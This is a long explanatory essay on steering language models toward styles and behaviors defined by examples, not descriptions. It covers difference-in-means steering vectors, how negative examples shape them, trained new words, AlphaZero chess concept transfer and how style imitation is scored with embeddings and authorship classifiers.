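# Controlling model behavior toward targets that are easier to show than to describe

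## What it means for a target to lack a verbal description

People mostly tell a generative AI model what they want in words, and for most purposes that works. But a writer's voice, a manner of handling awkward questions or the look of one illustrator's drawings can be easy to show in a few samples and hard to state as an instruction. An example-defined target is a behavior, style or attribute that people specify with texts or images that show it, without a description. Each of those texts or images is an exemplar. To steer models toward such targets, researchers compute a direction in the model's internal numbers from contrasting examples, train a new word or a small addition to the model's weights, or search for a prompt that reproduces what the exemplars show. Nobody can tell whether any of these methods works better than a careful description without first deciding what it means for a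 target to lack one.

### A columnist's voice

Bailey (2025), a columnist at the British magazine *New Statesman*, published extracts from a column that ChatGPT had written in imitation of hers. Its stated aim was "that mix of humour, frustration and hopeful insight" found in her work. The description fits her columns, but it would also fit those of many other writers. In the result, Bailey found clichés, two mentions of pizza (her favorite food) and none of the loosely related anecdotes that she can draw from her own life. A regular reader could probably tell the imitation from her own writing within a paragraph, but would probably struggle to write an instruction that would fix it.

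Recognizing a writer's voice is a different task from producing it, for models as well as readers. In *Can AI Replace Me Already?*, Hanania describes pasting about 500 words of his unpublished analysis of the *Iliad* into Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which named him as the author although he had never published on the subject. He then asked Claude and ChatGPT to write articles as he would. His prompts gave detailed instructions about the arguments and paragraph length, but little about the voice beyond his name.

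An author's name can serve as a very short description when the model's training has covered that author's writing. Most people don't have a name that works this way, and even a famous author's name may not work. In *ChatGPT is now refusing requests to write in famous authors' styles*, Moon (2026) reported in July that the chatbot was turning down requests to imitate well-known writers, living and dead.

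Some voices can be described more fully than their owners might expect. In The Transmitter's *Keeping it personal*, a columnist had Claude Sonnet 3.5 write the same opening paragraph twice, once in its default style and once under instructions based on an analysis of the column's voice, and found the difference striking. A paragraph can differ from the default without sounding like a particular person, but the experiment is still a reason not to call a voice indescribable after one failed attempt to describe it.

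### How a model receives a target

A language model's output depends on the prompt, the text that the user supplies. The user can describe the target there or, in few-shot prompting, include several exemplars and ask the model to follow them. Neither method changes the network. One risk of using exemplars is that the model can copy their wording. In *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026) asked models to rewrite texts in another person's style. Simply showing the model a sample and telling it to imitate the style earned high style scores, largely because the output reused the sample's wording.

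Other methods work inside the network. A language model passes its text through a stack of layers, and each layer turns the numbers it receives for a token into a revised set for the next layer. The vector of numbers at a given layer and token is an activation. In the model that Popp, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer*, used, there are 36 layers, and every activation between them consists of 2,560 numbers. Researchers can read these numbers while the model processes exemplars, and they can also change them while it writes. The simplest change is an addition:

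*a*′ = *a* + *λv*

Here *a* is the original activation, *v* is a direction called the steering vector, and *λ*, the steering coefficient, sets how strongly the vector acts. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) gives the example of a style direction for emoji-heavy answers, which is the mean of the activations collected by running the model on replies full of emoji.

The technique appeals to people whose targets are defined by examples because nobody has to name what the examples have in common. But if all the emoji-heavy replies also happen to be short and cheerful, the vector can include brevity and cheer too, and there is no written definition that rules them out.

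### Three reasons a description can fail

Suppose someone describes Bailey's voice to a model and gets a bland pastiche. There may be no short description of her voice in any human language, or there may be one that nobody has found. The prompt may also describe her voice well, but the model doesn't act on the description. People describe all three cases by saying "you can't put it into words", but different evidence is relevant to each.

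The model's failure to act on a good description is the easiest to demonstrate, because some targets, such as a word count, have indisputable descriptions. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, asked a model from Gemma, Google's family of small open models, for responses of 400 to 600 words, or of 600 to 1,000. On the instructions they tried, the unmodified model never met the requirement. Many more responses complied when they replaced the word "ensure" in the request with a new token trained on responses of the right and wrong lengths. To diagnose such a failure, one can give the same prompt to a human or a stronger model. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, did something close to this with prompts that conveyed a behavior through ten examples. Gemini 2.5 Pro performed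 quite well on them, while the much smaller Gemma-3-4B-IT fell far short of what a trained word achieved. The prompts therefore contained enough information, but the smaller model failed to use it.

To show that a target has a description nobody has found yet, someone has to find one that works, and the search may have to include odd wordings. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues trained a new word to produce single-sentence answers and asked Gemma for its synonyms. One of them was "lack". When they asked for "a lack answer" in the prompt, Gemma's average response shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the median response of a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, fell from 37 sentences to 4. There are better descriptions of brevity, but a person looking for wordings that shorten an answer would be unlikely to try "lack", so a list of phrases that seem sensible to people may leave out some that work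 on the model.

No experiment can prove that a target has no short description, but failed searches support the claim, and more strongly when the searches are harder and more varied. Tran and colleagues offer this kind of evidence for authorship. They hold that a writer's identity lies in the interplay of word choice, sentence rhythm, rhetorical organization and perspective, and that a written list of style descriptors oversimplifies it. Two methods that wrote out such descriptors before rewriting a text reproduced the target style less faithfully than steering did. That result is equally consistent with other explanations. The descriptors may have missed something an experienced editor would have caught, or the models, which had three to four billion parameters, may have been too small to carry out good ones. Distinguishing these explanations would take further tests, such as letting people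 revise the descriptors while seeing the style score, or giving the same descriptors to a much stronger model.

### The case for new words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim think that missing vocabulary is a general obstacle between people and AI systems. They assume that humans and machines divide up the world differently, so that some concepts are shared, some belong only to humans and some only to machines. They expect even the shared concepts to differ on close inspection. For example, a model's concept of sentiment or of good code may not match ours. On this view, understanding and controlling a model is a communication problem, which people can reduce by coining words for concepts that one side lacks.

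Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim draw an analogy to words in other languages that have no single-word English equivalent, such as the Dutch *gezelligheid* and the Korean *jeong*. They gloss *gezelligheid* as a sense of warmth, coziness and sometimes friendship in a social context, and *jeong* as an affection that develops only over time and can mix love with hate. They consider "affection" alone an inadequate translation of *jeong*. The glosses are themselves descriptions, though, and fairly short. One could measure how much they leave out, for instance by asking English speakers who have read the gloss of *gezelligheid* to sort photographs of cafés and comparing their choices with those of Dutch speakers. The position paper reports no such test.

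Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim give move 37 as an example of a concept that only a machine has. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played the move in the second game of its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. It surprised top players, and AlphaGo went on to win the game and the match. They suggest that a general concept lay behind the move, some pattern in the position that humans had not thought of and still do not understand. This is plausible, but one move cannot show which other positions would call for the same idea, or whether there was a reusable idea at all rather than just deep calculation in one game.

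A new word also helps guard against wishful labeling. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a unit in a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would rather give the model's version of sentiment its own name, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in systematic ways. The same caution applies to any direction computed from examples and given a familiar name.

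Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that a natural-language description may be possible for any concept, but argue that it may be too long to use. They are answering the objection that people regularly extend their knowledge by combining words they already have, so we may instead need a method for translating machine concepts into ordinary explanations. The objection adds that we cannot claim to understand something we cannot describe. Long descriptions are hard to build on. Someone without the word "house" could describe a house each time, but could not readily go on to "houseboat" or "courthouse". Useful words also have a workable level of detail. A word for the exact placement of the chairs around one table would almost never be useful, and "thing" is too broad to convey much.

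This reply assumes that long descriptions are inconvenient, but they are less so in a prompt than in conversation between people, because a prompt can hold several pages and the user has to write them only once. Length alone is therefore a weak reason to prefer a trained word or a steering vector. A stronger reason is that they make it easy to combine the unnamed quality with other requirements or adjust its strength. For example, a user may want an answer that has the quality and is also brief, or one that has a little less of it. Whether the model's output matches such requests has to be tested separately.

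Another objection is that scale will close the gap, as larger models come to share more human concepts. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim answer that systems that surpass people will by definition do things people cannot yet understand, so the set of concepts only machines have should grow. The objection still has some force for everyday targets such as a columnist's voice, because a larger model may well be able to act on a description that a smaller one could not use.

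### Chess concepts taught without words

If machine-only concepts exist, researchers should be able to find one that recurs across many situations, and perhaps teach it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to do both in chess, in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. AlphaZero, another DeepMind program, learned the game by playing itself, without copying human games. It combines a neural network, which rates positions and proposes moves, with a search through possible continuations.

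The search supplied the contrasts. For a given position, Schut and colleagues took the line of play that AlphaZero preferred and set it against lines that it had explored and rated lower. They recorded the network's activations along each line and looked for a vector *v* that solves

minimize ‖*v*‖₁ subject to *v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ at every step *t*,

where *z*⁺ₜ and *z*⁻ₜ are the activations at step *t* of the preferred and the inferior line. The constraint requires the concept to be at least as present in the preferred line throughout. (When the point of a plan is to avoid something, the inequality runs the other way.) Minimizing ‖*v*‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries, pushes most entries to zero and strips out whatever the contrast does not need. No human label enters at any stage.

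Most vectors found this way are useless or familiar, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice. To test whether a concept was teachable, they picked an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as its teacher in fewer than 20 percent of the positions exemplifying the concept. They trained this student on some of those positions and tested it on others. For comparison, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This test eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidates. To test novelty, they checked whether they could reconstruct the vector more accurately from activations on AlphaZero's own games than from activations on grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1 percent of the remaining candidates.

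Four grandmasters, who all held or had held world championship titles, then served as students. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, without help. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles of the same concepts. No one told them what any concept was or which puzzles belonged together.

An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, and by that measure all four improved. Their scores rose from 0 to 5 of 12, from 4 to 7 of 12, from 3 to 5 of 12, and from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Together they solved a quarter of the puzzles before the lesson and nearly half after it. Performance rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two.

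One concept shows why these ideas were hard to put into words. In its first puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural move. AlphaZero moved the bishop to g5, provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6 and only then retreated to e3. The detour weakened Black's king just enough to make a later queen sacrifice work. In another puzzle for the same concept, a quiet queen move prepared an unconventional pawn sacrifice near White's own king. A chess player can follow either explanation, but it is harder to say what the two plans share, as Schut and colleagues admit. They summarize the concept as exploiting an opponent's weaknesses and improving the placement of one's pieces, which would cover a large part of ordinary chess strategy.

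Schut and colleagues present the human study as a proof of concept, which seems right. The grandmasters may have learned only to look for stranger moves than usual. The work on the student network included a comparison with random positions to address this worry, but the human study did not. More important here, no grandmaster received a written account of a concept in place of the examples. The study gives some evidence that examples can convey an idea that even its discoverers struggle to put into words, but it doesn't show whether a better written account would have taught the idea just as well.

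### A working criterion

Nobody can prove that a target has no description, so a usable definition has to compare things people can try. A target is hard to verbalize for a given model to the extent that the best description found so far steers the model toward it less well than the exemplars do. If *E* is the exemplars' score and *D* is that description's score, on the same model and measure, the difficulty is *E* − *D*.

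Whether a target is hard to verbalize depends on the model. By this criterion, a response of 600 to 1,000 words was hard to verbalize for the Gemma model that missed that range every time, though any person would understand the request. Testing the same description on other models shows whether they fail too.

*E* in turn depends on how one uses the exemplars. Popp and colleagues gave a model three abstracts by a scientific author and asked for a new one in the same style. An automatic classifier attributed 28.1 percent of the results to the right author, compared with 31.0 percent when the model saw no exemplars. The rate without exemplars could be that high because authors tend to write about their own topics. Training a small addition to the model's weights to make use of such exemplars raised the figure to 49.8 percent but made the text much worse. In the experiments of Hewitt, Tafjord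 and colleagues, one target was an answer that has a higher probability under a stronger model than a reference answer does. Few-shot prompting with five exemplars succeeded 28 percent of the time, and a new word trained on many more exemplars succeeded 67 percent of the time. A weak few-shot result is therefore poor evidence that the exemplars contain little useful information.

*D* depends on how hard someone has searched. Further searching can raise the best score but never lower it, so for a fixed use of the exemplars, the measured gap is an upper limit. In the same experiments, trained words for seven simple behaviors closed on average 92 percent of the distance between the model's default and the exemplars. Replacing each trained word with the first synonym the model offered for it closed 25 percent, and using the best synonym closed 39 percent. Longer descriptions, which another model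 distilled from the answers to a twelve-question questionnaire, closed 83 percent. The measured gap therefore fell from 67 percentage points with the first synonym to 9 with the questionnaire descriptions.

One of the seven hardly changed. Its target was frequent use of the word "like", for which the trained word scored 103 percent, slightly above the exemplars, and the long description scored 32 percent. Yet the training texts came from a strong model that had been given a plain instruction to write that way, so a good description had existed from the start and the questionnaire had failed to recover it.

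## Computing a steering direction from contrasting examples

Steering with a vector requires two sets of texts but no description of the target. The standard method, difference in means, takes the model's average activation on texts that show the target and subtracts its average activation on texts that do not, so the second set affects the result as much as the first.

### The procedure

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, works through an example about impatience. A question offers $10 now or $100 after a week. The positive text is the question followed by the letter of the impatient answer, and the negative text is the same question followed by the letter of the patient one. Braun ran both through Llama 2-7B-Chat, a small chat model from Meta, and recorded the activation at layer 13, at the answer letter. He did this for 250 questions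 and computed

*v* = mean(*h*⁺) − mean(*h*⁻),

where *h*⁺ and *h*⁻ are the activations on the positive and negative texts. To steer, he applied the addition from the previous section, *h*′ = *h* + *αv*, to the output of the same layer every time the model produced a token. With a steering coefficient *α* of 1, it moves the average negative activation exactly onto the average positive one. Larger values push the model further than the examples went, and at high strengths the text deteriorates.

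An exemplar is usually a paragraph or more, with an activation at every token, but the calculation needs one vector per text. The simplest ways to get one are to average the activations or keep only the last. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) explains that published methods differ in this and other respects. Activation Addition uses a single pair of prompts and adds the resulting vector at one token position. Contrastive Activation Addition, the method Braun used, averages over many pairs, uses the activation at the last token and adds the vector at every position during generation. Inference-Time Intervention works on individual attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, and is meant specifically to improve truthfulness.

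A steering vector computed from only a handful of examples is likely to be unstable. For each of 36 behaviors, Braun measured the cosine similarity between vectors from random subsets of the examples and a vector from all 500 pairs. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. About 150 pairs were enough for a similarity above 0.95 on most behaviors. A columnist can supply hundreds of paragraphs, but someone who wants a model to write like three sample emails has far fewer examples.

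Computing *v* doesn't require pairing the examples. The average of the paired differences equals the difference between the two groups' averages, so shuffling the pairs doesn't change *v*.

### Other ways to get a direction

The same activations can yield other directions. One can take the first principal component of the paired differences, roughly the line along which they vary most. Its sign is arbitrary, so one has to check against the examples which way to push. One can also train a linear classifier, such as logistic regression, to tell positive activations from negative ones, and use its weights as the direction. Linear discriminant analysis computes such weights with a formula, multiplying the difference in means by the inverse of the covariance matrix within the two sets. This reduces the influence of directions in which texts from the same set already vary a lot.

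None of these is consistently best. *Knowledge-Graph-Gated Defactualization for Style-Controllable and Fact-Preserving Generation in Agentic Conversational AI* (2026) reports directions for an empathetic and a formal style. The two directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.41 when computed with principal components, 0.49 with logistic regression, and 0.53 with difference in means. The researchers chose principal components because the resulting directions overlapped least. But the model may represent empathy and formality in partly similar ways, so less overlap does not make a direction more accurate.

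Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, compared steering vectors based on principal components with vectors based on difference in means. On Gemma-2-9B, their version based on principal components scored 0.53 out of 2 on AxBench, a benchmark of open-ended concepts, while difference in means scored 0.48. On the Big Five personality traits, difference in means scored higher, with 77.2 out of 100 compared with 72.7 for principal components.

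Gradient descent can also train a steering vector directly, adjusting it until the steered model produces the desired kind of text. Popp and colleagues trained a network to predict a steering vector from an author's sample texts, and compared its predictions with vectors extracted in the usual way. The predicted and extracted vectors were almost perpendicular, with average similarities between −0.03 and −0.05, yet they reached comparable style accuracy. Two unrelated directions can therefore raise the same style score, so a good score does not show that a vector captures the model's own representation of the style.

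### How the negative examples define the target

Suppose that an activation had only three numbers, which measured sentence length, irony and how much a text is about local politics. A columnist's exemplars average (0.8, 0.6, 0.9). The vector then depends on what someone subtracts:

| Negative examples | Their average | Difference | Share of squared length on topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated texts | (0.2, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.6, 0.5, 0.8) | 51% |
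| Neutral rewrites of the columns | (0.2, 0.1, 0.9) | (0.6, 0.5, 0.0) | 0% |
| Other ironic columns on local politics | (0.2, 0.6, 0.9) | (0.6, 0.0, 0.0) | 0% |

When the negatives are unrelated texts, the topic accounts for 0.64 of the vector's squared length of 1.25, so adding the vector would push the model toward local politics more than toward either longer sentences or irony. Neutral rewrites have the same topic as the originals, so using them as negatives cancels the topic and leaves the longer sentences and irony. Using other ironic columns cancels the irony too, even though the exemplars haven't changed. The vector contains whatever distinguishes the exemplars from the chosen negatives.

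The same effect occurs in image steering. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) describes an age direction computed from pairs of prompts in which the young people tended to be women and the old people tended to be men. Steering along this direction changed the gender of the person in the image as well as their age.

Real activations have thousands of numbers without labels, so nobody can spot an unwanted topic by reading the vector. Xenos and colleagues measured the damage by planting one. For ten AxBench concepts, they built one set of examples with a natural mix of topics and another of the same size in which about 90 percent came from a single group of topics. Their vector ran from the average of all the concepts to the average of the target. On the skewed set it had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic direction,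 and its steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Deleting the topic component brought the score to 0.583. (The same operation turns (0.6, 0.5, 0.8) into (0.6, 0.5, 0.0) in the example above.)

Deleting a topic this way requires knowing which texts belong to it. Xenos and colleagues also propose a method that needs no topic labels. It keeps only directions along which the target's activations vary more than those of other concepts. It scored 0.543 on the skewed set. But it needs examples of other concepts, so someone with one author's texts would first have to collect texts in other styles for comparison.

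For writing style, the obvious remedy is to keep the content the same in both sets of examples. Tran and colleagues had a model rewrite passages in a simple, neutral style, without figurative or emotional language. They also used prompts that reversed one aspect at a time, such as making a funny passage serious or changing a first-person story to third person. The quality of these negative examples depends on the rewriting model. If the model keeps the order in which a columnist tells a story, that order cancels out of the vector, even if it is part of her voice. The vector will also steer away from any stock phrases the model adds, which the user may or may not want.

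*From Profiles to Steering Vectors* (2026) describes a method that uses the user's real answer as the positive example and the model's own answer to the same input as the negative. The resulting vector points from the model's default toward the user, which is convenient because steering starts from that default. The subtraction may leave more than style, contrary to the paper's claim, because the two answers can also differ in facts and opinions.

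Generating the positives is harder. *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation* (2026) rejects prompting a language model for passages with controlled content in different authors' styles as infeasible, because models imitate the styles too poorly. The researchers instead estimate which directions carry content. They train a LoRA adapter, a small low-rank addition to a model's weights, on statements of the content, then treat the directions it responds to most as the content to remove. Someone still has to choose how many directions to remove, and removing more may also remove some of the style.

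Balancing the examples doesn't remove every unwanted influence. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, used multiple-choice questions and randomized whether answer A or B showed the behavior. Some of their vectors still worked better when that answer was A, and others when it was B.

### Which activations to record

A text can show the target clearly and still yield a weak vector. The experiments in *Where Steering Signals Come From* kept the steering procedure fixed and varied only the activations that went into the vector. They covered 20 targets on three models with roughly seven to nine billion parameters. Eleven targets were things to mention, such as coffee, and seven were personas or styles, such as angry or emoji-heavy. The other two were refusing to answer and talking nonsense. Each vector came from 16 source texts.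 A steered answer counted as a success only if a judge model found that it both expressed the target and remained readable. The average success rates across models and types of target were:

| Text the model read | Last token | Average over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question | 47.6% | 33.3% |
| Instruction, question and answer | 24.8% | 42.6% |
| Answer only | 21.6% | 19.8% |

The best source for the steering direction was a prompt with an instruction, such as a request for emoji-heavy answers, followed by a question. The prompt contained no example of the target, and the researchers read the activation at the last token before the answer. They conclude that steering depends more on what the model is about to do than on what is already in the text.

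The researchers tested this explanation on tasks such as giving antonyms. Given "big", the model has to prepare the answer "small" before it appears in the text, but not afterward. Across 16 tasks of this kind, vectors recorded before the answer steered far better than vectors recorded from text that included it. They also removed the pre-answer direction from vectors computed from complete answers. On Gemma, this lowered the success rate of vectors computed from the instruction, question and answer from 52.1 to 30.5 percent.

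This is a problem for targets defined by examples, because nobody has an instruction that would make the model prepare the target. The user can instead have the model read the examples, or put several of them in a prompt as demonstrations, begin a new answer and stop just before it would show the target. With demonstrations alone, vectors read at the last token succeeded 16 to 28 percent of the time, depending on the model. Adding an instruction to the demonstrations raised the range to 39 to 64 percent.

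But for writing style, these averages probably overstate how much worse vectors from answers alone perform. On Gemma, difference-in-means vectors from answers alone succeeded 67 to 79 percent of the time for the seven personas and styles, depending on how the researchers read the tokens, but only 19 to 31 percent of the time for things to mention. A likely reason is that a style has to continue from one token to the next, so the model is still preparing more of it in the middle of an answer. Vectors from an instruction and a question reached 93 to 95 percent for the same personas and styles. However, all seven have familiar names, and the results could differ for an individual's voice.

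The size of the gap also depends on the judge. When Gemma-3-27B, a more permissive model, rescored the outputs, adding an instruction to the demonstrations still helped, but by much less. Demonstrations alone scored 72 to 83 percent, and demonstrations with an instruction scored 86 to 92 percent.

Demonstrations may produce a better steering direction if a closely matched prompt is used for the subtraction. Activations just before an answer also reflect the question and the chat format, which have nothing to do with the target. The researchers therefore subtracted the activation from a prompt that had the same final question and half-begun answer but lacked the material that called for the target. With averaged vectors on Gemma, this "tail subtraction" raised the success rate to 86.3 percent, from 60.1 percent with ordinary negatives and 28.8 percent with none. Someone with only exemplars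 could place them before the beginning of a new text, record the activation, and subtract the activation from the same beginning on its own. That would require neither an instruction nor negative texts. But the prompts the researchers describe for this method include an instruction, so how well it works with exemplars alone is an open question.

The source mattered less in experiments on multiple-choice questions. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tried seven prompt formats that used different combinations of an instruction, five demonstrations and a supplied answer. No format clearly did better than the others, although the similarity between vectors for the same behavior was as low as 0.07. These experiments measured only how strongly the model preferred one answer token to another, and a vector can shift that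 preference without being good enough to guide a page of prose.

### Predicting when a vector will fail

A vector with a positive average effect can still shift many individual outputs away from the target. Braun and colleagues found that steering made the target answer less likely on about a third of the test questions, with the share ranging from 3 to 50 percent across the 36 behaviors. Tan and colleagues had earlier found that the share was close to half for several behaviors.

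We can partly predict how well a vector will steer before the model writes anything. Braun and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the final vector. The differences pointed in similar directions for the six behaviors that were easiest to steer, but were scattered for the six hardest, with some perpendicular to the vector. Differences that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged, which also makes the vector shorter. For example, two perpendicular differences of length 1 have an average of length 0.71.

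The other warning sign is overlap between the positive and negative activations. Braun projected them onto the line through their two means and computed

*d*′ = |*m*⁺ − *m*⁻| / √(½(*s*⁺² + *s*⁻²)),

where *m* is the mean and *s* the standard deviation of the projected values in each set. A high *d*′ means that the two sets form separate clusters along the steering direction. Higher values went with larger effects and fewer outputs pushed the wrong way.

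Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this work to six models and 38 datasets. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio,

SNR = ‖*v*‖² / (Tr Σ⁺ + Tr Σ⁻),

which divides the squared length of the vector by the total variance within the positive and negative sets. Its correlation with steerability was 0.76, and agreement among the differences predicted nearly as well. Bhattarai and Alhanai then created artificial activations for which they knew the true direction of the target. There, the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely *v* pointed in that direction.

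A high ratio can still be misleading if a topic appears in the positives but not in the negatives. The artificial data had no such topic, because the other features varied independently of the target. In the three-number example, the squared length is 1.25 with unrelated texts as negatives and 0.61 with neutral rewrites. If the spread within the sets is the same, the vector from unrelated texts, which is contaminated by topic, has about twice the ratio of the clean one. These measures can indicate that a vector will be weak or erratic, but they cannot show that it captures what the user meant. Bhattarai and Alhanai also point out that their evidence is correlational and comes only from multiple-choice questions.

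Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, argue that when steering fails, a good vector often exists but people have tested it at the wrong layer or strength. In their experiments with 20 concepts on three models, the best layer varied by concept. Searching only the 15 layers where the differences agreed most reduced the average number of trials needed to get within 5 percent of the best score from 13.7 to 8.2, but noticeably hurt steering in 8 of 60 cases. Braun's experiments all used layer 13, so some of the behaviors that looked hard to steer might have been easier to steer at another layer.

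Robertson and colleagues also separate two kinds of disagreement between directions. For each concept, they used five pairs of contrasting prompts on each of 100 questions. If the pairs give different directions for the same question, the prompts are probably at fault and can be filtered or rewritten. If the pairs agree on each question but the direction changes between questions, the average direction suits few inputs well. Concepts with more of this second kind of disagreement had lower best scores, but the correlation was moderate (−0.46), and most of the variation in scores between concepts has other causes.

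### Targets that combine several traits

A voice usually consists of several traits, and whether one vector can represent them all depends on how they occur together. If almost every exemplar has both long sentences and irony, the differences point in similar directions, and *v* = (0.6, 0.5, 0.0) adds both traits. The user cannot get more irony without longer sentences, because *α* scales the whole vector, but the result may still resemble the exemplars.

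If instead half the exemplars have long sentences without irony and the other half have short sentences with irony, the differences (1, 0) and (0, 1) average to (0.5, 0.5). This vector pushes every output toward a mixture that no exemplar shows. With four such traits, perpendicular to one another and each present in a quarter of the exemplars, every difference would have a similarity of only 0.5 with the averaged vector. Tan and colleagues suggest something like this as one possible reason some behaviors are hard to steer. What people regard as one behavior may be several separate ones inside the model.

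Traits can also depend on the subject. A columnist who mocks ministers and writes gently about her children has a consistent voice to her readers, but the direction from neutral prose to hers may differ between the two kinds of column. Steering with the average of the two directions could then make the model mildly sarcastic about the children and too kind to the ministers.

It therefore helps to compare the exemplars' differences with one another before settling on one vector. Neutral rewrites are useful here because they give each exemplar a natural partner. The pairing doesn't change *v*, but it does affect how well the differences seem to agree. If the differences fall into groups, the user can compute a vector for each group and merge them, or look for the separate traits among the features of a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that breaks activations down into a few directions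 from a large learned dictionary. But if the groups correspond to subject matter, merging their vectors brings back the compromise. Robertson and colleagues found that better averaging did little for concepts whose direction changes with the input. They propose switching between vectors according to the input but have not tested this.

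## Judging whether an output matches the examples

When a target is defined only by examples, judges first have to work out from them what the target is, and they can reasonably reach different conclusions. One reader of Bailey's columns might look for the loosely related anecdotes and another for the rhythm of the sentences, so they could disagree about an imitation even though both know her work well. A request for 600 to 1,000 words doesn't have this problem, because anyone can count the words.

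Automatic measures also have to infer the target, and their mistakes are harder to notice. For example, a steering vector meant to capture a columnist's irony might also pick up her focus on local politics. If the scoring program also uses politics to recognize her writing, outputs with more politics will score higher, and the flaw in the vector will look like a success. Evaluators therefore need to check what besides style can raise a style score before they trust it.

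### Instruments for text

A style embedding is a vector from an encoder, a network trained to place texts by the same author, or in the same style, close together. An imitation's score is the cosine similarity between its embedding and that of an exemplar. Three encoders are common in this work. LUAR was trained on Reddit posts to match texts by the same author. StyleCAV was also trained on Reddit, but with contrasts meant to separate style from topic. StyleDistance was trained on artificial pairs of texts that express almost the same content in different styles.

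Tran and colleagues rescale the similarity so that it runs from 0 to 1:

Towards = (1 + cos(*E*(*y*), *E*(*t*))) / 2,

where *E*(*y*) and *E*(*t*) are the embeddings of the output and the target exemplar. On this scale, 0.5 means that the two vectors are perpendicular, so it is not half a match. Tran and colleagues also report an "Away" score, (1 − cos(*E*(*y*), *E*(*x*))) / 2, for the distance between the output and the source text *x*. Garbling the source would raise that score too, so it means little alone.

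Judging whether a similarity is high requires scores for real texts. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) reports the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the similarity, between Amazon reviews, using two reviews by each of 2,144 people. With a version of LUAR, the distance averaged 0.197 between reviews by the same person and 0.371 between reviews by different people, and a cutoff of 0.265 separated the two kinds of pair best. A same-author pair was closer than a different-author pair about 96 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for the encoder behind StyleCAV. Each person's two reviews covered different product categories, so the encoders were not simply matching product categories. They may still have used other content that recurs in a person's reviews, such as mentions of a husband or a bad back.

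An authorship classifier picks the most likely author of a text from a list. A verification model estimates whether the same person wrote two texts. In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead trained a separate GPT-2, a small early language model, from scratch on the books of each of eight authors. Each model predicted unseen text by its own author more accurately than text by the others. The same test could score an imitation, but few users have whole books of examples.

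A language-model judge takes the exemplars and one or two candidate texts and returns a rating or a choice. Human readers can do the same task. Both kinds of judge can give reasons, which helps when a score is surprising. In the survey by Tran and colleagues, for example, annotators could mark whether structure, tone, vocabulary or something else decided their choice.

These instruments can give very different results for the same outputs. Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, gave models five blog posts by one person and asked for a new one with specified content. A verification model attributed the output and the real post to the same person in only 19.4 percent of cases. Yet 82.7 percent of the outputs were closer to the imitated author's profile of word categories, punctuation and similar features than to other authors' profiles. The rate for real posts was about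 the same, 81.9 percent. Someone using only the profiles could have concluded that the imitations were as good as the originals.

### The content-only score and the ceiling

Popp and colleagues checked what their classifier responded to before using it to compare methods. They trained a small encoder to identify who wrote a scientific abstract, then discarded its final layer and kept its vectors. For a new abstract, the program finds the three nearest abstracts with known authors. It returns the name that at least two of them share or, if all three differ, the nearest abstract's author. Adding a new author requires only a few labeled abstracts, with no retraining.

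They then varied the content and the style separately. In each row of the table, the score is the share of abstracts that the classifier attributed to the target author, out of 203 possible authors:

| Whose paper the abstract describes | Source of the style | Attributed to the target author |
|---|---|---|
| Target author's | The author's real abstract | 53.2% |
| Target author's | Model with a LoRA adapter, imitating the author | 49.8% |
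| Target author's | Model's default style | 31.0% |
| Another author's | Model with a LoRA adapter, imitating the target author | 0.3% |
| Another author's | Model's default style | 0.0% |

Random guessing would score 0.5 percent. The default-style abstracts scored 31.0 percent although the model was given only an outline of each paper and nothing else by its author, so the classifier evidently relies partly on subject matter. It recognized the authors' real abstracts only 53.2 percent of the time, so even a perfect imitation should score about 53 percent.

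A score *s* therefore has to be read against the content-only score *r* and the ceiling *c*:

share of the range = (*s* − *r*) / (*c* − *r*).

An imitation that scored 40 percent would be 80 times better than chance, but it would have covered only 41 percent of the gap between the content-only score of 31.0 percent and the ceiling of 53.2 percent. That gap is only 45 abstracts (108 against 63), so a gain of three percentage points is about six abstracts. Both reference values change with the data. For a separate group of 328 authors, whom neither the classifier nor the generating models had seen in training, the content-only score was 22.9 percent and the ceiling was 41.5 percent.

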